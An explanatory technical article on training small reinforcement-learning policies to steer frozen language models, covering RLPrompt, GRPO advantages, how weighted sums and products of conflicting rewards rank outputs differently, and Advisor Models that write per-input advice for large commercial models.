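# Small Policies Trained by Reinforcement Learning to Steer a Frozen Language Model, and Weighted Sums versus Hypervolume-Type Rewards for Conflicting Goals

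## Background: a fixed model, a small trained policy and several rewards

A large language model generates text by giving every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a probability, drawing one, and repeating. What it generates depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set by training. The usual way to change its behaviour is fine-tuning, which changes the weights through more training. In steering, the developer keeps the large model's weights frozen and trains a much smaller steering policy to influence what goes into the model or what happens inside it. The developer usually trains the policy by reinforcement learning, in which the policy tries an action, a scoring function grades the result, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring actions more likely.

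Often each attempt gets several scores that conflict. For example, when the task is to change a sentence's tone but keep its meaning, edits that improve the tone tend to hurt the meaning. The training algorithm needs one number per attempt, so the designer has to choose how to combine the scores.

### Why leave the weights alone

Developers often have no choice but to leave the model fixed, because companies sell access to their strongest models through an API (application programming interface), which lets customers send and receive text but doesn't give them the weights. Some companies have also sold fine-tuning as a service, but they can withdraw it. OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning on 7 May 2026 to organisations that had never used it, and from 6 January 2027 even active customers will not be able to start new jobs. Other companies are moving the opposite way. Thinking Machines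 Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) describes a rented service that lets developers fine-tune models on their own data with a few lines of code, though only the models the service carries.

Tuning a large model also takes a lot of memory. *Operating Multi-Node Full Fine-Tuning on NVIDIA B300* (2026) counts about 16 bytes per parameter in a common set-up: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient (the direction in which to change it), and 12 for the extra copies and running averages that the optimiser keeps. For a model with 32.76 billion parameters, this comes to 525 GB, while each GPU in that experiment holds 275 GB. Running the same model needs only the 2 bytes per weight, about 66 GB in total, plus working memory. *Towards Training Private LLMs* (2026) estimates that training takes roughly six to eight times as much memory overall as running the model.

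The argument that a small policy saves compute and memory is weaker than it looks. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) trains small matrices added to the original weights, and Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret* cites research in which it matched full fine-tuning with about 67% of the compute. A small policy can also need a lot of memory. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), full fine-tuning of a 1.7-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning can take around 50 GB, because the software that generates the samples sits in the same memory.

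Fine-tuning a model on one task can also make it forget, damaging abilities that the training was not meant to change. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026) compared 19 models that had been through supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) with the original models. The fine-tuned models scored an average of 33.2 percentage points lower on general ability. In the worst of their nutrition models, the share of non-food queries recognised as such fell from 99.6% to 10.7%, so a model like this will respond to "Hello, world!" with a carbohydrate estimate.

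It is less clear how much of this forgetting is inevitable. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found that supervised fine-tuning causes more forgetting than reinforcement learning. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, attribute much of it to the training settings. Using a lower learning rate and smaller batches reduced their score on a new tool-use task by 1.03 points but preserved 9.27 points more of the old abilities. Sixteen of the 19 fine-tuned models that Tang and colleagues tested were popular downloads, so the 33-point loss is probably typical of the models people release, and careful tuning might cause a much smaller loss.

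Freezing the model avoids the dispute. Its weights do not change, so it forgets nothing, and switching the policy off restores the original model exactly. With the policy on, a bad prompt can still spoil an answer that the model would have got right alone. In *How to Train Your Advisor*, Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2026) train a small model to write advice for a large one. They tested for this kind of harm and found no loss on benchmarks other than the one they trained on. Lack of access to a model's weights is the strongest reason to steer it, since better tuning recipes reduce the other two problems, cost and forgetting.

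### The training loop

Steering systems of this kind share one loop:

1. The developer draws an input *x* from the training set, for example a sentence to rewrite.
2. The steering policy, whose trainable parameters are θ, samples an action *z*, for example a prompt.
3. The frozen model takes *x* and *z* and produces an output *y*.
4. Reward functions score *y*, one for each objective, and a fixed rule combines the scores into a single reward *R*.
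5. The training algorithm adjusts θ so that actions which led to high rewards become more likely. Nothing else changes.

The goal is to find the θ that gives the highest reward on average:

$$\max_\theta\; J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_{LM}(\cdot\mid x,z)}\,[\,R(x,y)\,]$$

Here *D* is the training set, π<sub>θ</sub>(z | x) is the probability that the policy gives to action *z* on input *x*, *p<sub>LM</sub>* is the frozen model, and each 𝔼 is an average over a random draw. In *RLPROMPT*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2022) set up an early version of this problem for short prompts, partly for models available only through an API.

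The action can enter at four places:

- **Prompt:** the policy writes a piece of text that accompanies the input, usually the same text for every input.
- **Advice:** the policy writes a new note for each input, which the frozen model receives along with it.
- **Activations:** the policy shifts the internal numbers that pass from one layer of the frozen model to the next, typically by adding a vector.
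- **Next-word probabilities:** the policy reweights the frozen model's probabilities just before each word is drawn.

Prompts and advice work through a text-only API. Shifting activations requires access to the model's internals, and reweighting requires at least the probabilities at every step.

### Learning without a gradient through the frozen model

Neural networks normally learn by working backwards through a calculation to find how a small change in each weight would change the final score. This method fails for two reasons when the action is text. An API does not expose the frozen model's internals, and words are discrete, so a word cannot be changed by a small amount to see how the score changes.

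Policy gradients get around both problems. For one input, the objective written out as a sum is

$$J(\theta) = \sum_z \pi_\theta(z\mid x)\sum_y p_{LM}(y\mid x,z)\,R(x,y)$$

Only π<sub>θ</sub> depends on θ. The frozen model and the reward are constants as far as θ is concerned, so the derivative falls on π<sub>θ</sub> alone. The identity ∇π = π ∇log π then turns the result back into an average that one can estimate by sampling:

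$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z\mid x)\,]$$

In plain words: sample an action, look at the reward, and raise the probability of that action in proportion. The developer has to run the frozen model but never has to differentiate it. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, give the general derivation, in which everything about the environment drops out because it does not depend on θ. In steering, the frozen model is part of the environment. (If the action is a shift in activations, a developer who holds the weights can also differentiate through the frozen model in the ordinary way.)

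The reward is noisy because it depends on two random draws, first *z* and then *y*, so a good prompt can get a poor output by chance. The method therefore needs many samples. As an illustration, Asawa and colleagues consider a run with 200 training examples, 20 passes through them and 8 samples per example in each pass. That requires 32,000 calls to the frozen model, which they estimate would cost thousands of dollars with a frontier model. They trained against cheaper models instead.

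A standard way to reduce the noise is to subtract a baseline from the reward. If all rewards are positive, the formula above raises the probability of every action sampled, good or bad. With a baseline, it raises the probability only of actions whose reward exceeds the baseline. The average gradient stays the same as long as the baseline does not depend on the action, because the action probabilities sum to one and the baseline term therefore averages to zero.

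### GRPO: grading on a curve

Where does the baseline come from? Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), long the standard algorithm for language models, trains a second network to predict the reward, and this network is typically about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) dropped the second network and introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It samples a group of outputs for the same question (64 in that paper) and uses the group's average as the baseline. The advantage of output *i*, the number that replaces its raw reward in the update, is

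$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose a steering policy samples four prompts for one input, the frozen model produces one output from each, and the outputs score 0.80, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.40. The mean is 0.55 and the standard deviation is 0.15, so the advantages are +1.67, −0.33, −0.33 and −1.00. The update makes the first prompt more likely and the other three less likely, especially the last. Every word in a prompt gets the same advantage, whether or not it contributed. GRPO also limits how far one update can move the policy and penalises drift from a reference copy.

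Deng and colleagues had already used the same normalisation formula across the prompts sampled for each input, because some sentences are easier to restyle than others and their rewards are therefore not comparable.

Because of the division by the standard deviation, scores of 0.56, 0.53, 0.53 and 0.52 give exactly the same four advantages as the scores above, so a spread of 0.04 trains the policy as strongly as a spread of 0.40. Nathan Lambert points out in his textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), that questions with nearly all answers right, or nearly all wrong, get larger advantages for this reason. If all the scores are equal, the formula gives 0/0. Implementations then set the advantages to zero, as Shen and colleagues explain, and the policy learns nothing from that group. Both effects matter when several rewards are combined into one score, because the combining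 rule determines how far apart the scores are and how often they tie.

### Several rewards at once

In this example, the task is to rewrite a line from a restaurant review, "The soup was cold and the waiter ignored us", so that it is positive but keeps its content. Each output gets a reward vector, a list with one score per objective. The scores in this table are invented. The last two columns give the GRPO advantages that each reward would produce on its own.

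| Output | Content | Style | Advantage, content only | Advantage, style only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. The soup was cold and the waiter ignored us. | 1.0 | 0.0 | +1.23 | −1.39 |
| B. The soup was refreshingly cool and the waiter gave us space. | 0.7 | 0.6 | +0.31 | +0.28 |
| C. Everything was wonderful! | 0.1 | 1.0 | −1.54 | +1.39 |
| D. The soup was cold but the waiter was fine. | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.00 | −0.28 |

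One vector dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one (*Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making*, 2019). In the table, B dominates D. In the other five pairs, neither output dominates the other, so dominance does not rank them.

The Pareto front is the set of attainable reward vectors that no other attainable vector dominates. If these four outputs were the only possible ones, the front would be A, B and C. An output on the front can still be poor, since A is the original sentence unchanged and C could be about any restaurant. But the front does rule out options that nobody should want. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) relates the front to utility functions, which express how much a user values each combination of scores. If we know only that the user prefers more of every objective, anything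 on the front might be the user's favourite.

That literature usually compares policies by their average rewards, whereas a language model's rewards are for single outputs. A policy's average rewards can look like a compromise between the goals even if none of its outputs is one. For example, a policy that produces A half the time and C half the time averages 0.55 on content and 0.50 on style.

The advantage columns show why training needs a single signal. The content reward makes A more likely and C less likely, and the style reward does the reverse. Each update moves the policy's one set of parameters in a single direction, so training needs a rule for how much content a gain in style is worth. Dominance alone does not provide that rule, because it leaves most pairs undecided. *Pareto Conditioned Networks* (2022) learns a set of best compromises and lets the user pick one after training.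 A developer who trains a single steering policy for a fixed trade-off has to choose that trade-off before training.

Shen and colleagues describe this step as a weighted sum with hand-tuned weights, which is the common choice. A developer can also multiply the rewards, use a measure such as hypervolume (the size of the region that a set of reward vectors dominates, measured from a worst-case corner), or compute a gradient for each reward and combine the gradients. The choice affects which outputs training favours, and a bad one can lead to objective collapse, where some rewards rise at the expense of others while the average still looks good. In the table, the plain average is 0.55 for C and 0.50 for D, although C leaves out both the soup and the waiter.

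## RLPrompt: a small network that writes a five-word prompt

RLPrompt, which Deng and colleagues introduced in 2022, trains a small network by reinforcement learning to pick the tokens of a very short prompt, usually five of them. Automatic methods for improving prompts at the time mostly either needed gradients from the language model or tried paraphrases of human-written prompts, and RLPrompt does neither. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, which makes roughly 3 × 10²³ possible five-token prompts, too many to test one by one.

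Although the design is still in use, the results are dated because the largest frozen model in the experiments, GPT-2-xl, had 1.5 billion parameters.

### The network

RLPrompt trains only a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a simple neural network with one hidden layer of 2,048 units and about 3.1 million parameters. The MLP sits between the body and the output layer of distilGPT-2, an 82-million-parameter language model whose own weights stay fixed. distilGPT-2 only helps write the prompt, and the frozen model that receives the prompt can be a different one.

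The prompt comes out one token at a time:

1. distilGPT-2 reads the tokens chosen so far and turns them into a vector of 768 numbers.
2. The MLP changes this vector.
3. distilGPT-2's output layer converts the changed vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.
4. The program draws a token, adds it to the prompt and returns to step 1 until the prompt is complete.

Training then follows the usual loop and updates only the MLP. The gradient passes through distilGPT-2's output layer to reach the MLP but never enters the frozen model.

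After training, the program takes the most probable token at each step instead of drawing one at random. This produces the same prompt every time, so the developer copies out the five tokens and discards the MLP.

### Soft Q-learning

Deng and colleagues used soft Q-learning because it often did better than an ordinary policy gradient in their early experiments. *Efficient (Soft) Q-Learning for Text Generation with Limited Good Data* (Guo, Tan and colleagues, 2021) had adapted this algorithm from robotics to text and used it to train an earlier prompt writer, which kept a distilled GPT-2 on a chosen topic. Producing a sentence with one of that writer's prompts took 0.07 seconds, compared with 5.58 seconds for PPLM, which alters the model's hidden states during generation.

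A Q-value, *Q(s, a)*, is the total reward to expect from adding token *a* to the partial prompt *s* and carrying on from there. Ordinary Q-learning estimates these values and then always picks the token with the highest one. Soft Q-learning maximises the reward plus the entropy of the policy, a measure of how random its choices are. The best policy for this combined goal is

$$\pi^*(a\mid s) = \frac{\exp Q^*(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}\exp Q^*(s,a')}$$

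A language model already applies this formula, the softmax, to its raw output scores. Guo and colleagues therefore treat those scores as Q-values, which requires no change to the network.

Write *V(s)* for the logarithm of the sum in the denominator, which measures how promising the partial prompt *s* is. The reward *r* arrives only when all *T* tokens are in place. Leaving out discounting (counting later rewards for less), the main loss is

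$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\tfrac12\Big(r - V_{\bar\theta}(s_t) - \sum_{l=t}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(a_l\mid s_l)\Big)^2\right]$$

Here θ denotes the MLP parameters, and θ̄ is a slowly updated copy treated as a constant. Guo and colleagues add a second loss of the same form that links each position only to the next one. They found that the loss above is very important because it ties every token directly to the final reward.

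At the first token, the loss is zero when the log-probability of the whole prompt equals *r* minus a constant, so training pushes each prompt's probability towards being proportional to *e<sup>r</sup>*. The scale of the reward therefore matters. If two prompts earn 0.6 and 0.5, the better one ends up only 1.1 times as likely. If the rewards are 100 times larger, it ends up about 22,000 times as likely. For style transfer, Deng and colleagues rescaled rewards from a range of 0 to 1 to a range of −20 to 80.

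Guo and colleagues train both on-policy, with samples from the current policy, and off-policy, with existing text. RLPrompt uses only their on-policy training. Existing text would have been little help, since nobody had a collection of good five-token prompts.

### Two repairs to the reward

RLPrompt normalises the rewards for each input to z-scores, as GRPO later did. For example, the policy might sample four prompts for each of two sentences, with outputs that score 0.90, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.70 for the easy sentence and 0.50, 0.30, 0.30 and 0.10 for the hard one. On raw scores, the worst prompt for the easy sentence looks better than the best prompt for the hard one. As z-scores, both sets become +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, so the policy learns which prompts did better than others for the same sentence.

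The same prompt can have a high z-score on one sentence and a low one on another, so during this training the policy also takes the sentence as input, although the reported prompts are fixed strings. Without z-scores, training tended to collapse. Even after Deng and colleagues retuned the reward scale to prevent this, it gave lower scores and varied more between runs than training with z-scores.

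Classification needed a different fix. To classify a film review, the frozen model fills in a blank after the review and the prompt, and the program compares the probabilities of two label words, such as "great" and "terrible". The obvious reward, the probability of the correct word, can be higher for a useless prompt than for an accurate one. For example, prompt A might give "great" 0.90 and "terrible" 0.05 for every review, while prompt B always gives the correct word 0.30 and the wrong word 0.10, with the rest going to other words. If half the reviews are positive, A's average reward is 0.475 and B's is 0.30, even though A classifies only half the reviews correctly and B classifies all of them correctly.

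RLPrompt instead bases the reward on the gap in probability between the correct word and the most likely wrong one. It multiplies the gap by 200 if the answer is correct and by 180 if it is wrong. Prompt A then gets +170 on positive reviews and −153 on negative ones, an average of 8.5, while prompt B gets 40 every time.

Deng and colleagues call this a piecewise reward and describe the general idea as a "large sudden increase" when the policy reaches a goal. With weights of 180 and 200, however, the reward passes through zero without a jump and rises slightly faster afterwards. In these examples, subtracting the rival word accounts for nearly all of the reward's effect. Still, training produced strong prompts more consistently with the piecewise reward than without it.

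### The results in 2022

The classification experiments used RoBERTa-large as the frozen model, with 16 training examples per class for each task. Across seven datasets, RLPrompt's five-token prompts averaged 75.8% accuracy and its two-token prompts averaged 74.4%. Fine-tuning averaged 69.5%. The best black-box baseline, which tunes 50 numerical "soft" tokens without gradients, reached 74.7%.

RLPrompt's lead over fine-tuning depends on which datasets are included. On four more datasets in the paper's appendix, fine-tuning scores 84.1% to RLPrompt's 68.0%, which puts fine-tuning ahead over all eleven, 74.8% to 73.0%. Deng and colleagues point out that tasks with many classes supply more training examples, which helps fine-tuning. That can't be the whole explanation, because fine-tuning also won on one two-class task, 89.0% to 81.2%.

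The other main test was rewriting negative Yelp reviews as positive and positive ones as negative. GPT-2-xl rewrote the reviews, and automatic classifiers scored the results for content, style and fluency. The joint score is the product of the three scores for each sentence, averaged over all sentences. DiRR, the fine-tuned comparison, is a GPT-2 whose weights were trained with reinforcement learning.

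| Method | Content | Style | Fluency | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 37.4 | 94.8 | 97.6 | 33.6 |
| Hand-written prompts, average of three | 64.2 | 91.5 | 93.2 | 53.4 |
| Best hand-written prompt | 72.1 | 94.8 | 91.6 | 62.3 |
| RLPrompt | 72.1 | 94.2 | 89.5 | 61.4 |
| RLPrompt, forced to be fluent | 52.4 | 96.2 | 94.6 | 46.7 |
| DiRR (fine-tuned) | 78.8 | 97.7 | 75.6 | 59.6 |

RLPrompt's prompts score eight points higher on average than the hand-written ones, but the best of the three hand-written prompts slightly beats RLPrompt's average. RLPrompt's advantage here is reliability, since its three prompts scored between 58.9 and 62.8, while the hand-written ones ranged from 47.4 to 62.3. Human raters scored DiRR slightly above RLPrompt, at 4.72 out of 5 against 4.63, although the automatic evaluation ranked RLPrompt higher.

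All the prompting results also depend on a generous selection step. For each sentence, Deng and colleagues sampled 32 rewrites and kept the one with the highest reward. Wang, Hu and Bing (2025), in *Evolving Prompts In-Context*, reran RLPrompt with and without this step. Most of its performance on GPT-2 came from the selection, since its joint score was 51.0 with the best of 32 rewrites and 10.4 with a single output made by picking the most probable token at each step.

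### Trained on a sum, judged by a product

The style-transfer reward is the sum of content and style, with equal weights. The joint score used for evaluation instead multiplies content, style and fluency, and the training reward does not include fluency.

The sum and the product of the content and style scores can rank two outputs differently. In the restaurant example, "Everything was wonderful!" has the higher sum, but "The soup was cold but the waiter was fine" has the higher product (0.24 versus 0.10).

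On Yelp the mismatch did little damage because style scores were already high. Even with no prompt, the best of 32 outputs scored 94.8 on style, so RLPrompt could raise the sum only by improving content. Content rose from 37.4 to 72.1, while style barely changed. Fluency, which was not part of the reward, fell by eight points.

In a second task, converting between Shakespeare's English and modern English, content and style conflicted. Compared with the hand-written prompts, RLPrompt scored 7 points lower on content (58.8 to 51.8) and 12 points higher on style (52.9 to 65.1). The joint score still rose from 22.2 to 26.7. But summing the two rewards does not distinguish a balanced gain from a lopsided one, a problem that a later extension, MORL-Prompt, addresses.

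### Gibberish prompts

The learned prompts look like nonsense. One for sentiment transfer contains "Parameters Comparison )=( Compare either", and a model given the prompt "imentariesariesaryary" sorts news articles by topic with about 80% accuracy. Some of the words do relate to the task, though. Prompts for sentiment classification often contain words such as "Absolutely" and "downright", and several style-transfer prompts are full of words about contrast. When Deng and colleagues strung intensifiers together by hand, "Absolutely VERY absolute VERY absolute" reached 92.7% accuracy on film reviews with RoBERTa-large but only 73.8% with GPT-2-large.

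The researchers also tried to make the prompts readable by limiting each choice to the 20 tokens that GPT-2 ranked most likely to come next. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, fell from about 254,000 to 82, but the content score also fell, from 72.1 to 52.4. One resulting prompt was "I love my life (", which is readable but unrelated to rewriting a review.

Good prompts can be readable. The best hand-written prompt was ordinary English and scored 62.3, though it was well over five tokens long. Five tokens of fluent English leave little room for an instruction, so fluent prompts of that length may score lower mostly because they are so short.

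More surprisingly, the gibberish often works on models other than the one it was trained for. A two-token prompt trained on RoBERTa-base scored 88.2% on that model and 89.9% on RoBERTa-large. Deng and colleagues report sharp drops when prompts move from larger models to smaller ones. For example, a prompt trained on RoBERTa-large fell from 90.7% to 76.8% on the small distilled version. Most of that drop comes from the smaller model being weaker, not from a failure to transfer, since even prompts trained on the smaller model reached only 78.5%.

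### Does gibberish still work?

RLPrompt did not work very well when Wang and colleagues ran it on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a 2024 model trained to follow instructions. It averaged 67.5% over six classification tasks, while showing the model one worked example gave 69.6%. On Yelp with a single output, RLPrompt scored 4.1 and the one-example method scored 54.4.

The same study also found gibberish prompts that work much better. Its program starts from a worked example and deletes tokens as long as performance improves, leaving broken text that averaged 77.5%. This suggests that RLPrompt's weakness is its search, which starts from scratch, and that modern models can still benefit from ungrammatical prompts.

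Results on newer models are mixed. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) searched for prompts made mostly of meaningless character sequences. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Qwen3.5-27B scored 55.2% with these prompts and 41.1% with the best standard prompt. For the 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, the gibberish prompts did worse, at 29.3% against 36.7%. When the aim was to make the larger model always choose option A, gibberish prompts reached 56.7% and a direct instruction reached 92.2%.

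The accuracy gain calls for some caution because the baseline was oddly low. In the same experiments, Qwen3.5-27B solved only 33% of MATH-500 problems with a standard step-by-step prompt, whereas *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) reports 85.2% for a DeepSeek reasoning model before any prompt tuning. The gibberish prompts kept a little English to set the answer format, so part of the gain may come from making answers easier for the grader to find.

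*Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (Duan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence that models can extract meaning from unreadable text. The researchers scrambled short passages into strings that two 7-billion-parameter models could translate back. GPT-4o, which was not used to find these strings, correctly answered 88% of simple questions about the scrambled passages, against 98% for the plain ones. On arithmetic problems, scrambling reduced its accuracy from 95% to 53%. *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (2025) finds that the effect of optimised prompts comes largely from a few tokens, mostly nouns and punctuation, and that most tokens in these prompts are rarer than those in natural prompts.

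### What later optimisers do instead

Most current prompt optimisers write long, readable instructions and learn from more than a score. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) runs a prompt on a few examples, then gives a language model the transcripts, the scores and any written feedback, such as a compiler's error message. The model identifies what went wrong and rewrites the prompt. If the new prompt does better on those examples, it joins a pool of candidates.

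GEPA chooses which prompt to revise next from a kind of Pareto front, in which each validation example counts as a separate objective. A prompt that gets the top score on even one example can stay, unless another prompt dominates it. On four tasks, this method raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 points when GEPA always revised the best prompt so far.

Agrawal and colleagues also compared GEPA with GRPO, which they used to train the model's own weights. Over six tasks with Qwen3-8B, GEPA averaged 54.9 and GRPO averaged 48.9. GEPA needed about 3,900 runs of the system per task, while GRPO needed 24,000. But GRPO scored higher on competition mathematics, 38 to 32.

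Readable prompts do not always transfer between models either. GEPA's prompts for Qwen3-8B improved GPT-4.1 Mini by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 points for prompts tuned on GPT-4.1 Mini itself. But *Beyond the Answer* (2026) found no reliable benefit from using prompts tuned on DeepSeek-V3.2 with other models, and on Claude Sonnet 4.6, hand-written prompts did better than the transferred ones on both benchmarks.

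Newer tools change parts of this method. *PrefPO* (2026) learns from comparisons between pairs of outputs, and its average of 0.875 is about the same as GEPA's 0.870. *FAPO* (2026) beat GEPA in 9 of the 12 comparisons where both changed only prompts. FAPO can also change the sequence of steps around the model when rewriting prompts is not enough.

Researchers still use reinforcement learning to construct prompts. *GRL-Prompt* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) trains a small policy to select and order worked examples for the frozen model rather than write text. The current system most similar to RLPrompt is *RLPE* (Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar, 2026). It also produces one fixed prompt for the whole task, so the model trained to write the prompt can be discarded afterward.

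The prompt writer is a 9-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO. It is far larger than RLPrompt's network and receives much more information. Its input includes ten of the frozen model's attempts at the task, each marked right or wrong. Singhal and colleagues also removed training questions that the frozen model always got right or always got wrong, whatever the prompt, because these provide no training signal.

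On a collection of puzzles, the frozen model scored 51.6% with the resulting prompts, compared with 44.8% with prompts by GPT-5.6 Sol and 41.4% with prompts by Claude Opus 5. The resulting prompts also gave the best score on a set of hard reasoning problems, by a smaller margin. On block-stacking plans, the model scored 46.6% with them, behind its score with GEPA and well behind the 58.1% it reached with Claude Opus 5's prompts.

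## Advisor Models: a small model that advises a large one

An adviser writes a new note for each input, unlike RLPrompt, which gives every input the same five tokens. Asawa and colleagues (ICML 2026) train such advisers with GRPO and call the method Advisor Models. Their usual adviser is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about 7 billion parameters. The advisers steer frozen commercial models such as GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.

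In one task, the frozen model writes a review of a book or film for a named user. Each user has a preferred review length, which the prompt does not mention. Matei, for example, wants ten words. Before training, the adviser recommended 500 to 600 words for Matei's review of *Frankenstein*, and after training it recommended 8 to 10.

### Three forms of advice

In the basic form, the adviser writes a note, and then the frozen model answers. Nobody has to write examples of good advice, because the reward depends only on the answer.

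In the three-step form, the frozen model makes a first attempt, the adviser comments on it, and the frozen model revises. This gives the adviser an attempt to check, and it worked better than the two-step form on tax problems. It also doubles the number of calls to the frozen model at deployment, although during training the developer can generate the first attempts once and reuse them.

The multi-turn form is for agents, which take actions such as running a command and then see the results. The adviser writes a new note every five actions. Asawa and colleagues also tried letting the agent decide when to call the adviser, but frontier models rarely called it.

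Training against cheap models costs little, about $10 for a run of 64,000 calls. Because the advice is ordinary text, a developer can then use the adviser with an expensive model. An adviser trained with GPT-4o mini raised Claude 4.5 Sonnet's score on review length from 0.433 to 0.836.

### Hidden preferences

The reward for review length is

$$R = \frac{1}{1 + |L - L^*|/L^*}$$

where *L* is the length of the review and *L*\* is the length the user prefers. For Matei, a 20-word review earns 0.5 and a 100-word review earns 0.1. GPT-4o mini alone averaged about 0.47, which is worse than it looks, since an empty review would earn 0.5 from every user. With the trained adviser, it averaged 0.96. On a similar task about reading level, the adviser raised accuracy from about 58% to 100%.

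A third task involves two preferences. The frozen model writes worked maths solutions for students who differ in whether they like questions to the reader and whether they like to see several methods. A solution scores 1 if it meets both preferences, 0.4 if it meets one and 0 if it meets neither. The score for meeting one lies between the 0 that a product would give and the 0.5 that an average would give. The trained adviser scored 0.946, so at least 91% of the solutions must have met both preferences. The baseline scored 0.42.

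GEPA, the prompt optimiser from the previous section, did no better than the baseline on any of the three tasks, although it could use the reward function as often as the adviser's training did. A fixed prompt could still do the job, since "Matei: 10 words; Alex: 1,000 words" would easily fit into one, but GEPA's search didn't find such a prompt.

A test with 100 users is better evidence for separate advice. GPT-4o mini scored 0.62 alone, 0.63 with a fixed prompt that listed everyone's preferences, and 0.85 with an adviser. But GPT-4o mini is weak by current standards, and a newer model would probably make better use of the list.

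The instructions also partly revealed the preferences by telling the adviser to think about length. Without this hint, it reached only 0.749 in the usual five passes through the data and needed another 25 to catch up. The reward also ignores the quality of the review. After training, the advice for Matei even included a finished review, "Frankenstein is a well-crafted horror book that is easy to read," which left GPT-4o mini with very little to write.

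### Translation and taxes

Kalamang is a language with so little written material that most models know almost nothing about it. In this task, the frozen model translates a Kalamang passage into English with the help of sample translations from one book. The score, chrF, measures how many short strings of characters the translation shares with a reference translation, on a scale from 0 to 100. The same adviser, trained with GPT-4o mini, produced these results:

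| Frozen model | Alone | With the adviser |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 33.1 | 45.8 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 40.2 | 45.1 |
| GPT-5 | 46.2 | 47.8 |

The three models' scores are 13 points apart without advice and less than 3 points apart with it, which suggests that the adviser does much of the translating. In an early version of the paper, Asawa and colleagues found that the adviser often wrote several complete translations and the frozen model picked one, a behavior they call over-advising. GPT-5 gains little, probably because it already translates about as well as the adviser.

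*Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* (2026) criticises advisers for mostly supplying plans, which rely on the frozen model's own reasoning, instead of knowledge that the model lacks. The criticism doesn't apply to Kalamang, where this adviser does supply such knowledge. Advice helped least with ordinary mathematics, where GPT-4o mini improved only from 62% to 65%.

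On tax problems, an adviser based on Qwen3-8B raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 67.2% to 85.6%. The test set has only 25 problems, so each is worth 4 points and the gain is between four and five problems. The scores must be averages over repeated runs, because they are not multiples of 4. Averaging reduces the effect of randomness in the model's answers, but not the margin of error from testing on only 25 problems, which is about 18 points either way for a score of 67%.

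The published figures for this task are inconsistent. In the early version, which used GPT-4.1 mini, advice raises accuracy from 56% to 64% according to the text, but to 72% according to a table. Asawa and colleagues' abstract on the ICML site reports a 71% improvement for GPT-5, while the relative increase for GPT-5.2 is 27%.

### A software agent with two goals

The software task has two rewards that can conflict, since the agent should fix a bug but also take as few steps as possible. The bugs come from a single Python library, Tenacity, and the frozen model is Gemini 2.5 Flash. An attempt that reaches 40 steps counts as a failure. The reward is

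$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the bug is not fixed} \\ 0.5 + 0.5\cdot\dfrac{40 - \text{steps}}{40} & \text{if it is fixed} \end{cases}$$

The second line simplifies to 1 − steps/80. The rule therefore multiplies correctness, which is 0 or 1, by a speed factor between 0.5 and 1. A failure scores 0 however fast it is, and any success scores more than 0.5.

The table compares this reward with a plain average of the solve rate and a speed score, (40 − steps)/40. The last two columns are rough estimates that treat solved and unsolved attempts as equally long.

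| Set-up | Bugs fixed | Steps | Reward used | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 61.2% | 19.1 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| With untrained adviser | 52.6% | 13.7 | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| With trained adviser | 61.2% | 14.4 | 0.50 | 0.63 |

The untrained adviser scores higher than no adviser on the plain average but lower on the product. Its average is higher, even though the agent fixes fewer bugs with it, because quick failures still earn points for speed.

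All of the time saving comes from adding an adviser. Training the adviser made the agent slightly slower, at 14.4 steps instead of 13.7, but brought the solve rate back to 61.2%. In one published example, the untrained adviser wrote a long plan that included a guess at the fix, whereas the trained adviser told the agent to search the code for one word. This may explain the difference, since a wrong guess could easily lead an agent to finish early without fixing the bug.

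However, training on this reward can still lower the solve rate. A successful attempt always scores higher than a failed one, but training maximises the average reward over many attempts. If an adviser cuts the steps from 19.1 to 14.4, the solve rate can fall to about 56.8% before the average reward drops below that of the agent alone.

When every attempt in a group succeeds, the rewards differ only in speed, so GRPO's division by the standard deviation also gives speed full weight. When every attempt fails, the rewards are equal and the adviser learns nothing from that group, so Asawa and colleagues had good reason to remove training problems that Gemini 2.5 Flash failed to solve in five tries.

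According to the body of the paper, the adviser cut Gemini 3 Pro's steps from 31.7 to 26.3, a 17% reduction, but the abstract gives the reduction as 24.6%. That figure matches the result for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model used in training, whose steps fell from 19.1 to 14.4. The adviser also reduced GPT-5's steps from 8.1 to 7.1, with no significant change in its solve rate.

### Can advice do harm?

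To check for lost abilities, Asawa and colleagues had an adviser trained on review length advise on maths problems. The frozen model's accuracy did not change significantly. They found the same with GPT-5 mini on maths, Kalamang and a coding test. The early maths test had only 100 problems, though, so it could have missed a loss of a few points.

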